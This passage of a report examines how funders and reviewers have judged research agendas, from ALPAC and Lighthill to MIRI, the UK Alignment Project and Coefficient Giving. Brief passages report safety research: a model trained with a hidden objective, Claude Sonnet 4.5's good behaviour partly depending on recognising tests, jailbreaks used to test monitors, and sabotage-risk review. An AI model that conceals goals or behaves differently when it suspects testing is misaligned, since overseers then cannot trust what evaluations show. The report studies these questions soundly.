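All four advisers had a competing idea of what alignment research should look like. In June 2016, during the review and possibly near its end, they and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which called for experiments on machine learning systems. One adviser contrasted "Inductive Coherence" with work the adviser considered typical of good research, an improvement to a popular learning algorithm that corrected its tendency to overestimate how well it would do. When asked for better approaches than MIRI's, another listed papers by Christiano, Steinhardt and others, and admitted that the list was "a very biased sampling of the literature".

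In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, where its advisers Amodei and Christiano then worked. It published no comparable review of their side of the field by mathematicians sympathetic to MIRI.

A neutral panel would have been hard to find, since most people who knew the agenda well had worked with MIRI or wanted to. Christiano had ties to both sides and judged the agenda more favourably than the other advisers did. The rival agendas do not explain the academics' reviews, which were at least as harsh about "Asymptotic Convergence" as the adviser's review. The rival agendas are a better reason to doubt the verdict on relevance, which rested on the advisers alone.

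### Papers as a measure of progress

Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky had argued that the most useful work would state a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was unsolved. He expected the eventual solution to have a core so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that", and he considered a complicated proof a sign that MIRI was still confused. He therefore thought difficult papers were the wrong thing to look for.

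Many important ideas look obvious afterwards, but so do many trivial ones. One way for a funder to tell them apart is to see what they lead to. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to respect logical relations, so that two claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" showed how to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. Soares wrote that the simple methods for these two tasks conflicted, and that trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

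The reviewers therefore saw the two halves of the idea separately. They were right that neither half was difficult, as Soares conceded, but the funder could learn little from this about whether MIRI was making progress. A review of the whole line of work six months later would have given the academics something much better to judge.

### MIRI after the grants

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years to its support for MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) names a committee, rather than a programme officer, as the grant's investigator. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million, partly from a second donor, which brought the total to about $14.6 million. It does not appear to have published the in-depth reassessment it had planned in 2016.

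MIRI's research also became harder to assess. The machine learning agenda, which Open Philanthropy had seen as one reason for hope in 2016, lost its leading researchers within about a year. In 2018 MIRI announced that it was working on new research directions and would keep most results private, in case they helped others build dangerous AI sooner. In December 2020 it reported that this newer work had made too little progress and that MIRI was moving away from it.

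MIRI's leaders grew steadily more pessimistic. In January 2024 they announced that they now put policy and public communication ahead of research, because they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The Agent Foundations team left MIRI that year to continue its work elsewhere, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

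### The mathematics elsewhere

Other people have carried on parts of the agenda. Kosoy developed her work into a broader mathematical theory of how agents learn. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where researchers study how to estimate mathematical quantities without proof, a problem close to the one MIRI's logical uncertainty papers addressed. They hope to apply the answer to the inner workings of neural networks. In 2025, Google researchers published a theory of agents that must predict themselves and one another. The theory drew on the "grain of truth" work that Open Philanthropy had left out of its review.

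All of this work is still theoretical, and no leading developer has reported using logical induction to train or check a model. The strongest systems of 2026 came out of deep learning, the case in which the advisers had most strongly expected the agenda to be of little use. Their forecast covers the 20 years to 2036 and has held up well so far. MIRI had hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but that has not happened.

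Soares's other belief, that aligning very capable systems will be extremely hard without a principled understanding of their reasoning, remains unsettled. The advisers thought developers could manage without that understanding, and they could be wrong about this even if they were right that MIRI's mathematics would not supply it. MIRI's leaders gave up on all technical work as too slow, including the kind the advisers preferred, so MIRI's retreat from research does not show that it came to agree with them.

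Because of Open Philanthropy's money, a shortage of funds cannot explain why MIRI's mathematics has no practical use yet. MIRI had several million dollars a year and was free to choose its problems until its own leaders changed course. Neural network researchers in 1988, by contrast, could blame their meagre results on two decades of neglect.

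## How funders and laboratories judge alignment agendas

In 2025 and 2026, funders made many of their choices among alignment agendas before any outside reviewer had read a proposal. Their staff wrote lists of the research they wanted, and reviewers then judged how well each proposal fitted the list. AI companies also chose among agendas when they decided what their safety teams would work on. The main example here is the British government's Alignment Project, because it has described its procedure in detail.

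### The Alignment Project's priorities

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with £15 million. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) names eight people who wrote the priorities, including Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist. They asked how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if the systems try to, and how to build systems that don't try. They divided these questions into problems for particular disciplines so that economists and complexity theorists, for example, could work on problems familiar to them.

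The eight deliberately chose areas that they thought other AI safety researchers underrated. The Alignment Project also told applicants that it described some areas in more detail mainly because the institute's teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that the detail was not a ranking. Many of the alignment problems concerned scalable oversight, especially debate, which Irving had helped to invent in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find flaws.

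Researchers could propose other topics, and the agenda referred them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. But applicants had only 500 words to explain their problem and how they would solve it. Anyone with an unlisted idea had to use some of those words to explain why it mattered, while an applicant working on debate could point to an existing list of open questions.

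### Advisers and backers

UK AISI says seven expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. They include the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser and another adviser, Andrea Lincoln, endorsed the project specifically for seeking provable guarantees, so at least two of the seven already favoured that approach.

Some of the advisers also have ties to AI companies or to particular agendas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which did much to develop AI control, one of the project's two main subjects. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the start of the assessment, and its advisers did not formally choose the projects,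 so Bengio may have had no part in that award.

AI companies supply part of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million raised by February 2026, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can ensure that very capable AI is safe, and that the company wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each backer to score applications by its own criteria. The guidance does not explain how much those scores counted, so the companies may have had a good deal of influence over which projects were funded, or almost none.

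### How the institute chose 60 projects

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

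The institute's own researchers, called research sponsors, assessed the short first applications. They judged whether the proposal was relevant to the project's priorities, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. An application had to pass all five criteria. "Actionable" meant having tangible outputs and a route to practical use, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) assured applicants that the institute did not prefer quick results to long-term ones, or experiments to theory.

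The innovation criterion required more than incremental improvement on existing work. This is common in grant competitions, but it makes replications of other people's experiments harder to fund. Failed replications did much to expose the weaknesses of cold fusion and of Hopfield's travelling salesman network.

Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. The institute kept the sponsors off the final panel because people who help write a proposal tend to become its advocates. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions, all outside the sponsors' control. The institute publicly named its advisers, but its award announcement did not name the reviewers.

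This separation was sensible, but about 94% of the unsuccessful applications had already failed at the first stage, which the institute's staff judged. The timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the first decisions, although the institute had set it before it knew how many people would apply. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not find out whether a reader had misunderstood them or correct the mistake.

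The procedure did attract capable people from outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. A panel of established alignment researchers might never have thought to request either project.

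But the procedure never required anyone to decide whether, for example, debate deserved more money than interpretability. The institute had set out most of what it wanted in its priorities, and reviewers judged whether each project was good of its kind. This is peer review with some relevance review, applied to single projects lasting up to about two years.

### Payments, reports and the missing second round

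The institute pays its grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. This is a strict form of staged funding, but the milestones mostly test whether a team has delivered what it promised. When the grant ends, the project's own staff check a final report to see whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. A team could deliver every paper on time without showing whether its line of research will ever help to align a powerful system.

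The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of the round, and it would be early for one, since many of the grants are probably still running. In February 2026 it promised to open another round that summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason. The institute did expect to offer other academic grants. Part of the explanation may be that Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the project have left to found Resolution, the new alignment research organisation.

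### One director's bet at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that also backs the Alignment Project, planned to spend £59 million on a single agenda, Safeguarded AI, which is more than twice the Alignment Project's budget. David Dalrymple, the programme director who designed the programme, published his reasoning in 2024 and invited comments, but he did not have to persuade a panel that his agenda was better than its rivals.

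Dalrymple's plan was an ambitious version of the research on formal guarantees. People and AI systems would together write the model and the specification for something as complicated as an electricity grid. An AI system would then propose actions with a proof that they met the specification, and a simpler program would check the proof before allowing the actions.

ARIA originally planned to give about £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning this required, but it has since dropped that plan and concentrated on the mathematical tools. The change makes sense because companies' general-purpose models had become good at mathematics and programming so quickly that a public agency had little reason to build its own. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the programme's social side.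 In September 2026 the programme was still open to funding applications.

A programme director can change course like this much faster than a committee can, but the decision then depends on how well one person understands the field. Dalrymple published his reasoning, so critics had something specific to dispute, but ARIA did not have to answer them.

### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and stars the eight that staff most wanted to fund. Most of the starred areas involved experiments on current language models, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour that developers had tried to prevent, or testing whether a monitoring system could catch a model working against it.

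Proposals faced a high bar in three areas, which were marked with a dagger: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, more transparent kinds of model, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A funder might reasonably be stricter about moonshots, since they are easy to propose and very hard to assess. The choice can seem strange, though, because the same document includes a warning that perhaps none of the current approaches will work on superintelligent systems. Anyone with an entirely new agenda would have learned that the field's largest funder preferred other work.

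Open Philanthropy wrote that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to identify the most important research objectively. It also consulted its technical advisers. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, suggests in its description of the work, *Coefficient Giving*, that writing part of such a call usually involves a long literature review and gathering opinions from many outside people. Outsiders therefore influence the choice of areas, but the public cannot see who they are or what they advise.

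Researchers applied in 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. For a small grant, a fuller description and a short video call would usually be enough.

### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving has since become even faster. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first speaking to him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

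Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant is 320 times the sum the same funder gave MIRI in 2016 after a review involving twelve researchers. Resolution will certainly receive $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, not on its research results.

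There is a serious argument for this speed. Coefficient Giving's staff think AI could transform society within a few years, and new organisations need time to hire and plan. If they are right, a careful year-long review could use up much of the time in which the research would be useful. They also run a large portfolio (226 grants in 2025, by Manifund's count), so they can tolerate some failures.

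But a very large grant also affects other people's research. Resolution acknowledges that it may compete with other new organisations for the few experienced researchers, and that it could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, and admits that all of them could fail. It intends to publicise any obstacles it finds, but in its launch announcement it does not name any result that would make it abandon one of these lines.

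The same few people are also involved at several stages. Irving helped write the Alignment Project's priorities, now leads Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grantee, and will have a small budget for grants to others. Shlegeris advises the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for his organization, Redwood. Because of these overlaps, support for scalable oversight from the Alignment Project, Coefficient Giving and Resolution does not amount to three independent opinions.

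Some future funding will also be tied to AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of philanthropy for AI safety depended on two stock market listings. Donors whose fortunes come from AI companies would then fund research that might embarrass the companies.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method it had helped to develop. Sparse autoencoders were then the most widely studied approach to finding interpretable concepts inside a language model.

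At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because the model stores many more concepts than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to disentangle them. It converts the activations x into a far longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses f to reconstruct the activations as closely as it can. If the reconstruction is x̂, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

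‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how many entries in f are active, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active, which makes the list easier to read but the reconstruction worse. Many of the entries, called features, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular landmark or an error in a computer program.

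DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 of them for its openly available Gemma 2 models, so that researchers elsewhere would not have to pay to train their own.

### The test against a simple baseline

Nanda's team chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high. The weights are learned from examples that people have labelled. The team compared this probe with ones that used the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations.

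Researchers then tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training examples, because a monitor that worked only on familiar wording would be of little use. These prompts included jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards.

The plain linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the single best feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar ones, but was clearly worse than the baseline on unfamiliar prompts.

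The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. That probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information that mattered. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

A known defect may partly explain this. A feature that seems to represent words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word responds instead. Anyone relying on the general feature would miss such cases without knowing it.

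The team concluded that it should give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and keep them as one tool among several. This conclusion was narrower than the headline claim that interpretability had failed. The probe that outperformed the autoencoders also uses the model's internal activations, so the result is evidence for one kind of interpretability over another.

### Objections and later results

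The main objection is that the test suited the baseline. The team knew which concept it wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it, and a probe is designed to be trained on such examples. Autoencoders need no labels, and they appeal mainly because they might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for. Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

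This limits what the test showed, but a single unlucky task does not explain the result. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with standard ones on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where autoencoders might have been expected to help. They found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Nanda co-wrote the study, so it was not a fully independent check. But a Stanford group had reported in January 2025 that autoencoders were also worse than simple methods at steering what a model writes.

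The steering result depended partly on how researchers chose the features. Dana Arad and colleagues found that steering improved two- to threefold, and became competitive with methods that need labels, when they picked features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activated them. An agenda's supporters could make this kind of correction in a formal reply.

Anthropic meanwhile found uses for sparse autoencoders that were closer to their original purpose. In early 2025 it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. But these teams also had the training data, while the fourth had neither the data nor access to the model's internals, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed.

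Later that year, Anthropic used the features to examine how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed during training. Features related to recognising artificial or suspicious scenarios had become stronger, and when researchers suppressed them, the model behaved badly more often in some tests. This result helped to show that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising possible tests, which makes it a better argument for autoencoders than a high score at spotting harmful prompts would be.

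DeepMind also kept working on the method, releasing a second Gemma Scope collection for newer models in December 2025. That month, Nanda's team applied the lesson of its negative result to interpretability as a whole. It proposed choosing projects by whether they made measurable progress on realistic tasks, with simple methods as the baseline.

The decision looks sound on the evidence the team had. It was also easy to reverse, and other laboratories continued the research, so a mistaken rejection would probably have come to light. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy had already asked for ways of finding features other than sparse autoencoders, and had noted how few cases there were in which interpretability beat methods that look only at a model's outputs. The team was still unusually candid in publishing, unprompted, the evidence against a method on which it had partly built its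 reputation.

This test is much harder to copy for other agendas. Nanda's team had a task, a score and a simple baseline, as in the common-task evaluations that DARPA ran for speech research. Researchers who study what it means for an agent to have a goal have none of these. If laboratories judged every agenda by such tests, they would tend to favour those that already have something to measure.

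### Surveys and consensus documents

Surveys could in principle show what a wider group thinks. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated research areas in AI reliability and security, 105 in all, on their importance and on how much progress more effort would bring. All but one found at least one area promising on both counts. Tests for dangerous capabilities and for deception were rated highly, as was research on how new abilities emerge as models grow.

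The survey had about half as many respondents as areas, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Respondents also rated areas of research rather than agendas, so someone could rate oversight as very important and still think debate was a poor way to achieve it.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much as their number. In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell broadly into two groups, which saw AI either as a controllable tool or as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Several alignment agendas start from this idea, so a poll of AI experts would include many people who had never heard the reasons for the research. Polling only alignment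 specialists would avoid this, but most of them would already have accepted those reasons.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including China and the United States. It divides research into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Getting companies and researchers from rival countries to endorse one document was an achievement, but it was done by including nearly everything. The document does not rank the areas, so it offers little help to a funder who can afford only half of them.

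Arb Research, a small research consultancy, publishes an overview of technical AI safety with funding from Coefficient Giving. It covers dozens of agendas and, for many, lists recent papers, funders and the people involved. Arb invites readers to report mistakes and promises to correct them, which is a modest right of reply. The overview is a good guide to who is doing what, but each agenda gets only a short entry, and the compilers moved their own opinions of the field into a separate article.

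The overview lists OpenAI's "public alignment agenda" as "None", apart from one researcher's personal views. An outside reviewer cannot assess an agenda that a company has not written down, even if its teams publish many good papers.

### The review that nobody has published

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent review of a whole alignment agenda that gave the researchers a formal right of reply. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is still the closest, but the funder ran it itself and examined only a handful of recent results.

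A few later assessments have some of the right features. In 2023 anonymous writers published long critiques of Redwood Research and of Conjecture, a London company, after showing each organisation a draft. The critiques were independent and the organisations could respond, but readers could not check who the critics were or what stake they had. The critiques covered management and hiring as well as research.

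The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, uses panels of named experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its summer 2025 index, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. The grades cover companies' overall policies and practices, so they do not show whether a particular line of research is worth funding. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development, which makes its verdicts easier for companies to dismiss.

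The most useful precedent is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that one of Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic published the report and the review together in October 2025. METR had to examine only one claim about one model. An agenda is much larger, and nobody has yet paid outsiders to examine one in this way.

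## What the reviews have in common and where they differ

The table covers seven reviews, counting the Department of Energy's two separately. It omits the Alignment Project and similar programmes because their reviewers judged individual proposals, not whole fields.

| Review | Reviewers | Evidence | Criterion | Recommendation | Effect on funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALPAC, 1964–66 | Six people, none still active in machine translation | Prices, supply of translators, rating experiment, 17 witnesses | Early savings or an operational need | Fund computational linguistics and help for human translators | American support for machine translation stayed low for about 20 years |
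| Lighthill, 1972 | One applied mathematician | Two months of reading, letters and conversations | Value to industry or to the study of the brain | No costed advice, but a forecast that "category B" would lose its funding | About ten lean years in Britain |
| DARPA, 1987–88 | Neural network researchers, with engineers and chip designers | 77 applications and published comparisons | Performance against conventional methods | $390 million over eight years | $33 million for 17 months |
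| Cold fusion, 1989 | 23 scientists from related fields | Experiments, theory and visits to six laboratories | Whether the heat and the fusion were real | No special programme, but ordinary grants for careful experiments | No federal programme |
| Cold fusion, 2004 | 18 scientists | A paper and a day of talks by supporters | The same | Much the same | No dedicated programme until 2023 |
| Human Brain Project, 2014–15 | 27 people from inside and outside the project | Both sides' arguments, the project's plans and its management | Sound governance and balanced science | New management, fewer goals, cognitive neuroscience restored | The project continued until 2023 |
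| MIRI, 2016 | Eight academics and four of the funder's advisers | Five recent results | Technical quality and relevance to AI risk | None; most reviewers were unimpressed | $500,000, a third of the yearly sum considered |

Reviewers from inside a field were usually kinder to it, with exceptions such as Hays and Oettinger on ALPAC.

### Four separate judgements

A review can be judged on four separate things: whether the reviewers described the existing results correctly, whether their forecast came true, whether the funder followed their advice, and whether the report caused what happened next. People tend to combine these by calling the whole review right or wrong.

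The reviewers did best at describing existing results. ALPAC made mistakes about prices and Lighthill left out recent work, but machine translations in 1966 really were poor, and so were most AI programs in 1972. ALPAC's worst omission was that scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had chosen machine translation when they could have had human translation. Troike's *The Future of MT* (1976) cites this in calling the committee's conclusion "not strictly justified". A flawed assessment can still lead to a sensible funding decision, however. Troike thought the cut in funding was timely, since the existing projects had largely exhausted the possibilities of the day.

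The forecasts have a more mixed record. Lighthill was right about the next 25 years of speech and translation but gave funders poor guidance. DARPA's reviewers backed the right field, though partly for mistaken reasons.

Funders often did not follow the reviewers' advice. The American agencies cut machine translation but apparently never paid for the centres in computational linguistics that Pierce proposed, and Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite mostly unfavourable reviews.

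DARPA's speech research is the clearest case of a funder ignoring a reviewer. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that he did this against the advice of a National Academy committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts recalled Pierce saying the task was impossible.

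HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the programme's targets, which included a 1,000-word vocabulary, and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start. Some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the second five years Roberts had planned. Dragon Systems' 1997 dictation program grew directly out of the Carnegie Mellon work, so Roberts was right to ignore the advice, although the product took a quarter of a century to arrive.

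This history also weakens Church's claim that Pierce's interventions caused the long gap in funding. Speech researchers won a $15 million commitment only two years after Pierce's hostile letter. DARPA's large-scale funding stopped after the disputed test and resumed in 1984.

### Machine translation in other countries

Comparing countries is the best available way to find out how much of machine translation's decline the ALPAC report caused. If the report caused much of it, the field should have done better in countries whose governments had not commissioned the report.

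Canada funded machine translation research for a while after ALPAC. The University of Montreal had set up a centre for computational linguistics in 1965 with money from the National Research Council of Canada. Around 1970, four years after ALPAC, the centre decided to concentrate on machine translation and renamed itself TAUM, according to *TAUM-AVIATION* (Isabelle and Bourbeau, 1985). The government's Translation Bureau took over the funding in 1973, hoping for practical results. On May 15, 1975, it gave TAUM a contract for a system to translate weather forecasts. By then, the publicly funded research had gone on for ten years (Thouin, 1981).

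TAUM delivered a first version of the system, TAUM-Météo, a year later, and Canada's environment department used it every day from 1977. Macklovitch (1984) puts its output at more than 11,000 words a day, or about 4 million a year. Isabelle and Bourbeau put it at 8.5 million a year, so either the workload was growing quickly or the two sources counted differently. The system rejected about 20% of its input, but its translations of the rest needed no revision.

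ALPAC defined machine translation as useful output without human editing and found none for general scientific text. Météo met that definition about ten years later because it translated only weather forecasts. Its success shows that researchers could have pursued a narrower goal, though it does not contradict the committee's finding.

Canada also had a need for translation that ALPAC had not found in Washington. As the government extended official bilingualism, the Translation Bureau's output rose from 73 million words in 1968–69 to 276 million in 1981–82. By then the bureau employed about 1,800 people.

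TAUM's next project lost its funding much as the American ones had. In 1976 the group began work on a system for translating aircraft maintenance manuals, and its staff grew from seven to 20. An independent evaluation in 1980 concluded that the system could not soon translate cost-effectively. ALPAC had reached the same answer fourteen years earlier, using the same criterion of practical payoff. By 1981 the system still produced nothing for 20–40% of sentences, and people normally had to revise what it did produce. The Translation Bureau stopped paying, and the group disbanded.

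Kittredge (1981) describes 1971–75 as "lean and lonely" years in which Canada and France were the only Western countries with substantial research projects. The main French group, in Grenoble, had begun in the early 1960s, and Ghita (2022) finds no apparent effect of ALPAC on it. Even with steady support, the Grenoble group had not put a system into practical service by about 1980, and neither had a German team in Saarbrücken, according to Hutchins (1990).

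Historians usually date the Soviet boom in machine translation from about 1955 to 1965, according to *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation* (Gordin, 2020), so it was over before ALPAC published anything. One Moscow group claimed to have solved the fundamental problems of machine translation, but colleagues publicly exposed its results as false, according to *Historical sketch of machine translation in Eastern and Central Europe* (Hutchins, 2013).

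Soviet research continued on a smaller scale. Olga Kulagina began a new system for translating French into Russian in 1967, and experts rated about two-thirds of its output good in 1974–75. Most of the other work was theoretical, largely because computers were scarce. In 1974 the government brought the groups together in an All-Union Translation Centre, which aimed to deliver translations regardless of quality.

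Japan is a less useful comparison because its main government project, led by Makoto Nagao at Kyoto University, began only in 1982. However, Hutchins credits Japan and Europe with continued progress while American research was neglected.

These histories suggest that ALPAC helped to keep American funding low but did not cause machine translation's slow progress. Canada and France continued with similar methods and, apart from Météo, had produced little by 1980. Some American projects had also ended before the report came out. *Machine Translation in North America* adds two to those already known, at the National Bureau of Standards in 1963 and Berkeley in 1964. The comparison with Canada and France is imperfect because officials abroad could also read ALPAC, which may be one reason so few Western countries had projects in the early 1970s.

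### American AI after 1973

DARPA, which supplied most of the American money for AI, had begun to change its policy before Lighthill wrote his report, though the report is sometimes blamed for cuts in the United States as well as Britain. In 1969 Roberts gave AI its own budget line, so he had to justify it to the Defense Department and Congress. That November, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military use. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, cites similar legislation from 1973 aimed at DARPA in particular.

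The Defense Department responded to Lighthill by appointing its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where Nilsson and his colleagues had built a mobile robot. The National Research Council, following Fleck, attributes the shift to Lighthill's report and the panel's, but it also quotes the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country". The new laws and the disputed speech programme were pushing DARPA the same way, so nobody can say how much the British report contributed.

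American AI did not collapse in any case. DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, though the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. According to the Communications of the ACM article, the main American computing society's AI group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, and the famous laboratories may well have suffered while the subject spread elsewhere. Still, the group almost tripled in size in five years, which would be unlikely during a general AI winter.

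The government also remained interested in AI. According to War on the Rocks, in 1981 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to make a very large difference to defence in the 1990s. Federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

### Patterns and exceptions

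In several cases the terms of reference determined much of the outcome. The Human Brain Project's mediators had to propose a new structure, so they never considered whether to close the project. DARPA's organisers had arranged for a spending plan before the study began. The Communications of the ACM article claims that the research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers, claims only that the council gave Lighthill a steer, which is the safer conclusion.

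ALPAC is a partial exception because the agencies set no standard and the committee chose its own. Cold fusion is a clearer exception, since the energy secretary's instructions would have allowed the 1989 panel to support the claim. Different reviewers reached a similar verdict in 2004, using evidence that supporters had selected. Instructions probably matter less when the evidence is as weak as it was for cold fusion.

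Reviewers also found short-term payoff much easier to judge than long-term promise. ALPAC could look up the price of a translation, and the Canadian evaluators could estimate the cost of revising a manual. Nobody had a comparable figure for what statistical methods might achieve by 1997, or for the chance that MIRI's theorems would one day help align an AI system. But even short-term targets can be hard to judge. DARPA gave its speech researchers a vocabulary target and a deadline, and people still disagreed about whether HARPY had met the target, because they had not agreed on the test.

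More people also hear about a report than read it, and later summaries sometimes repeat its mistakes. Hutchins (2014) says ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation. That figure seems to come from the committee's faulty price comparison, which mixed Russian and English words.

The committee's support for computational linguistics was easier to forget. A blogger who reread the report for a survey of the field admitted having forgotten this message, "if I ever knew" (*These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, Earning My Turns, 2008). Meanwhile, the name ALPAC had become a byword for disaster. Margaret King introduced a 1984 conference panel with a paper called "When is the next ALPAC report due?"

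Favourable reviews seem to make less of an impression than critical ones. Few people now remember that the British research council's own computing committee reviewed AI favourably. DARPA's study is much less famous than *Perceptrons*, the book whose influence it helped to reverse.

### Famous reviews as a sample

Most of these reviews are well known because they involved a bitter dispute or a large change in funding, so they are a poor guide to what reviews usually do. *Use and non-use of research evaluation* (van der Most, 2010) searched 18 journals and found only about 15 studies of the effects of research evaluations, leaving aside peer review and the British system of grading university departments. In a survey of 18 Scandinavian evaluations, respondents rarely noticed any effect on the level of funding. *The impacts of research field evaluations on research practice* (Luukkonen, 1995)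 drew on interviews with about 90 scientists in four Nordic countries whose fields research councils had evaluated. The evaluations had minimal impact on the scientists' research, though the scientists considered them useful.

However, in an American survey that van der Most describes, about 70% of the science and technology programmes that measured their performance reported moving money as a result. These were managers' own accounts, which can be mistaken. One Nordic interviewee believed that an evaluation had led directly to a new research council, but officials had decided to create it before the evaluators started work. Researchers who blame ALPAC or Lighthill for everything that happened afterwards may be making the same mistake.

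A favourable review can be just as ineffective. When a committee evaluated Norwegian nuclear physics in 1984, the physicists persuaded it to criticise the low funding of basic science in general. The research council agreed but had no more money to give, and some of the physicists changed their line of work.

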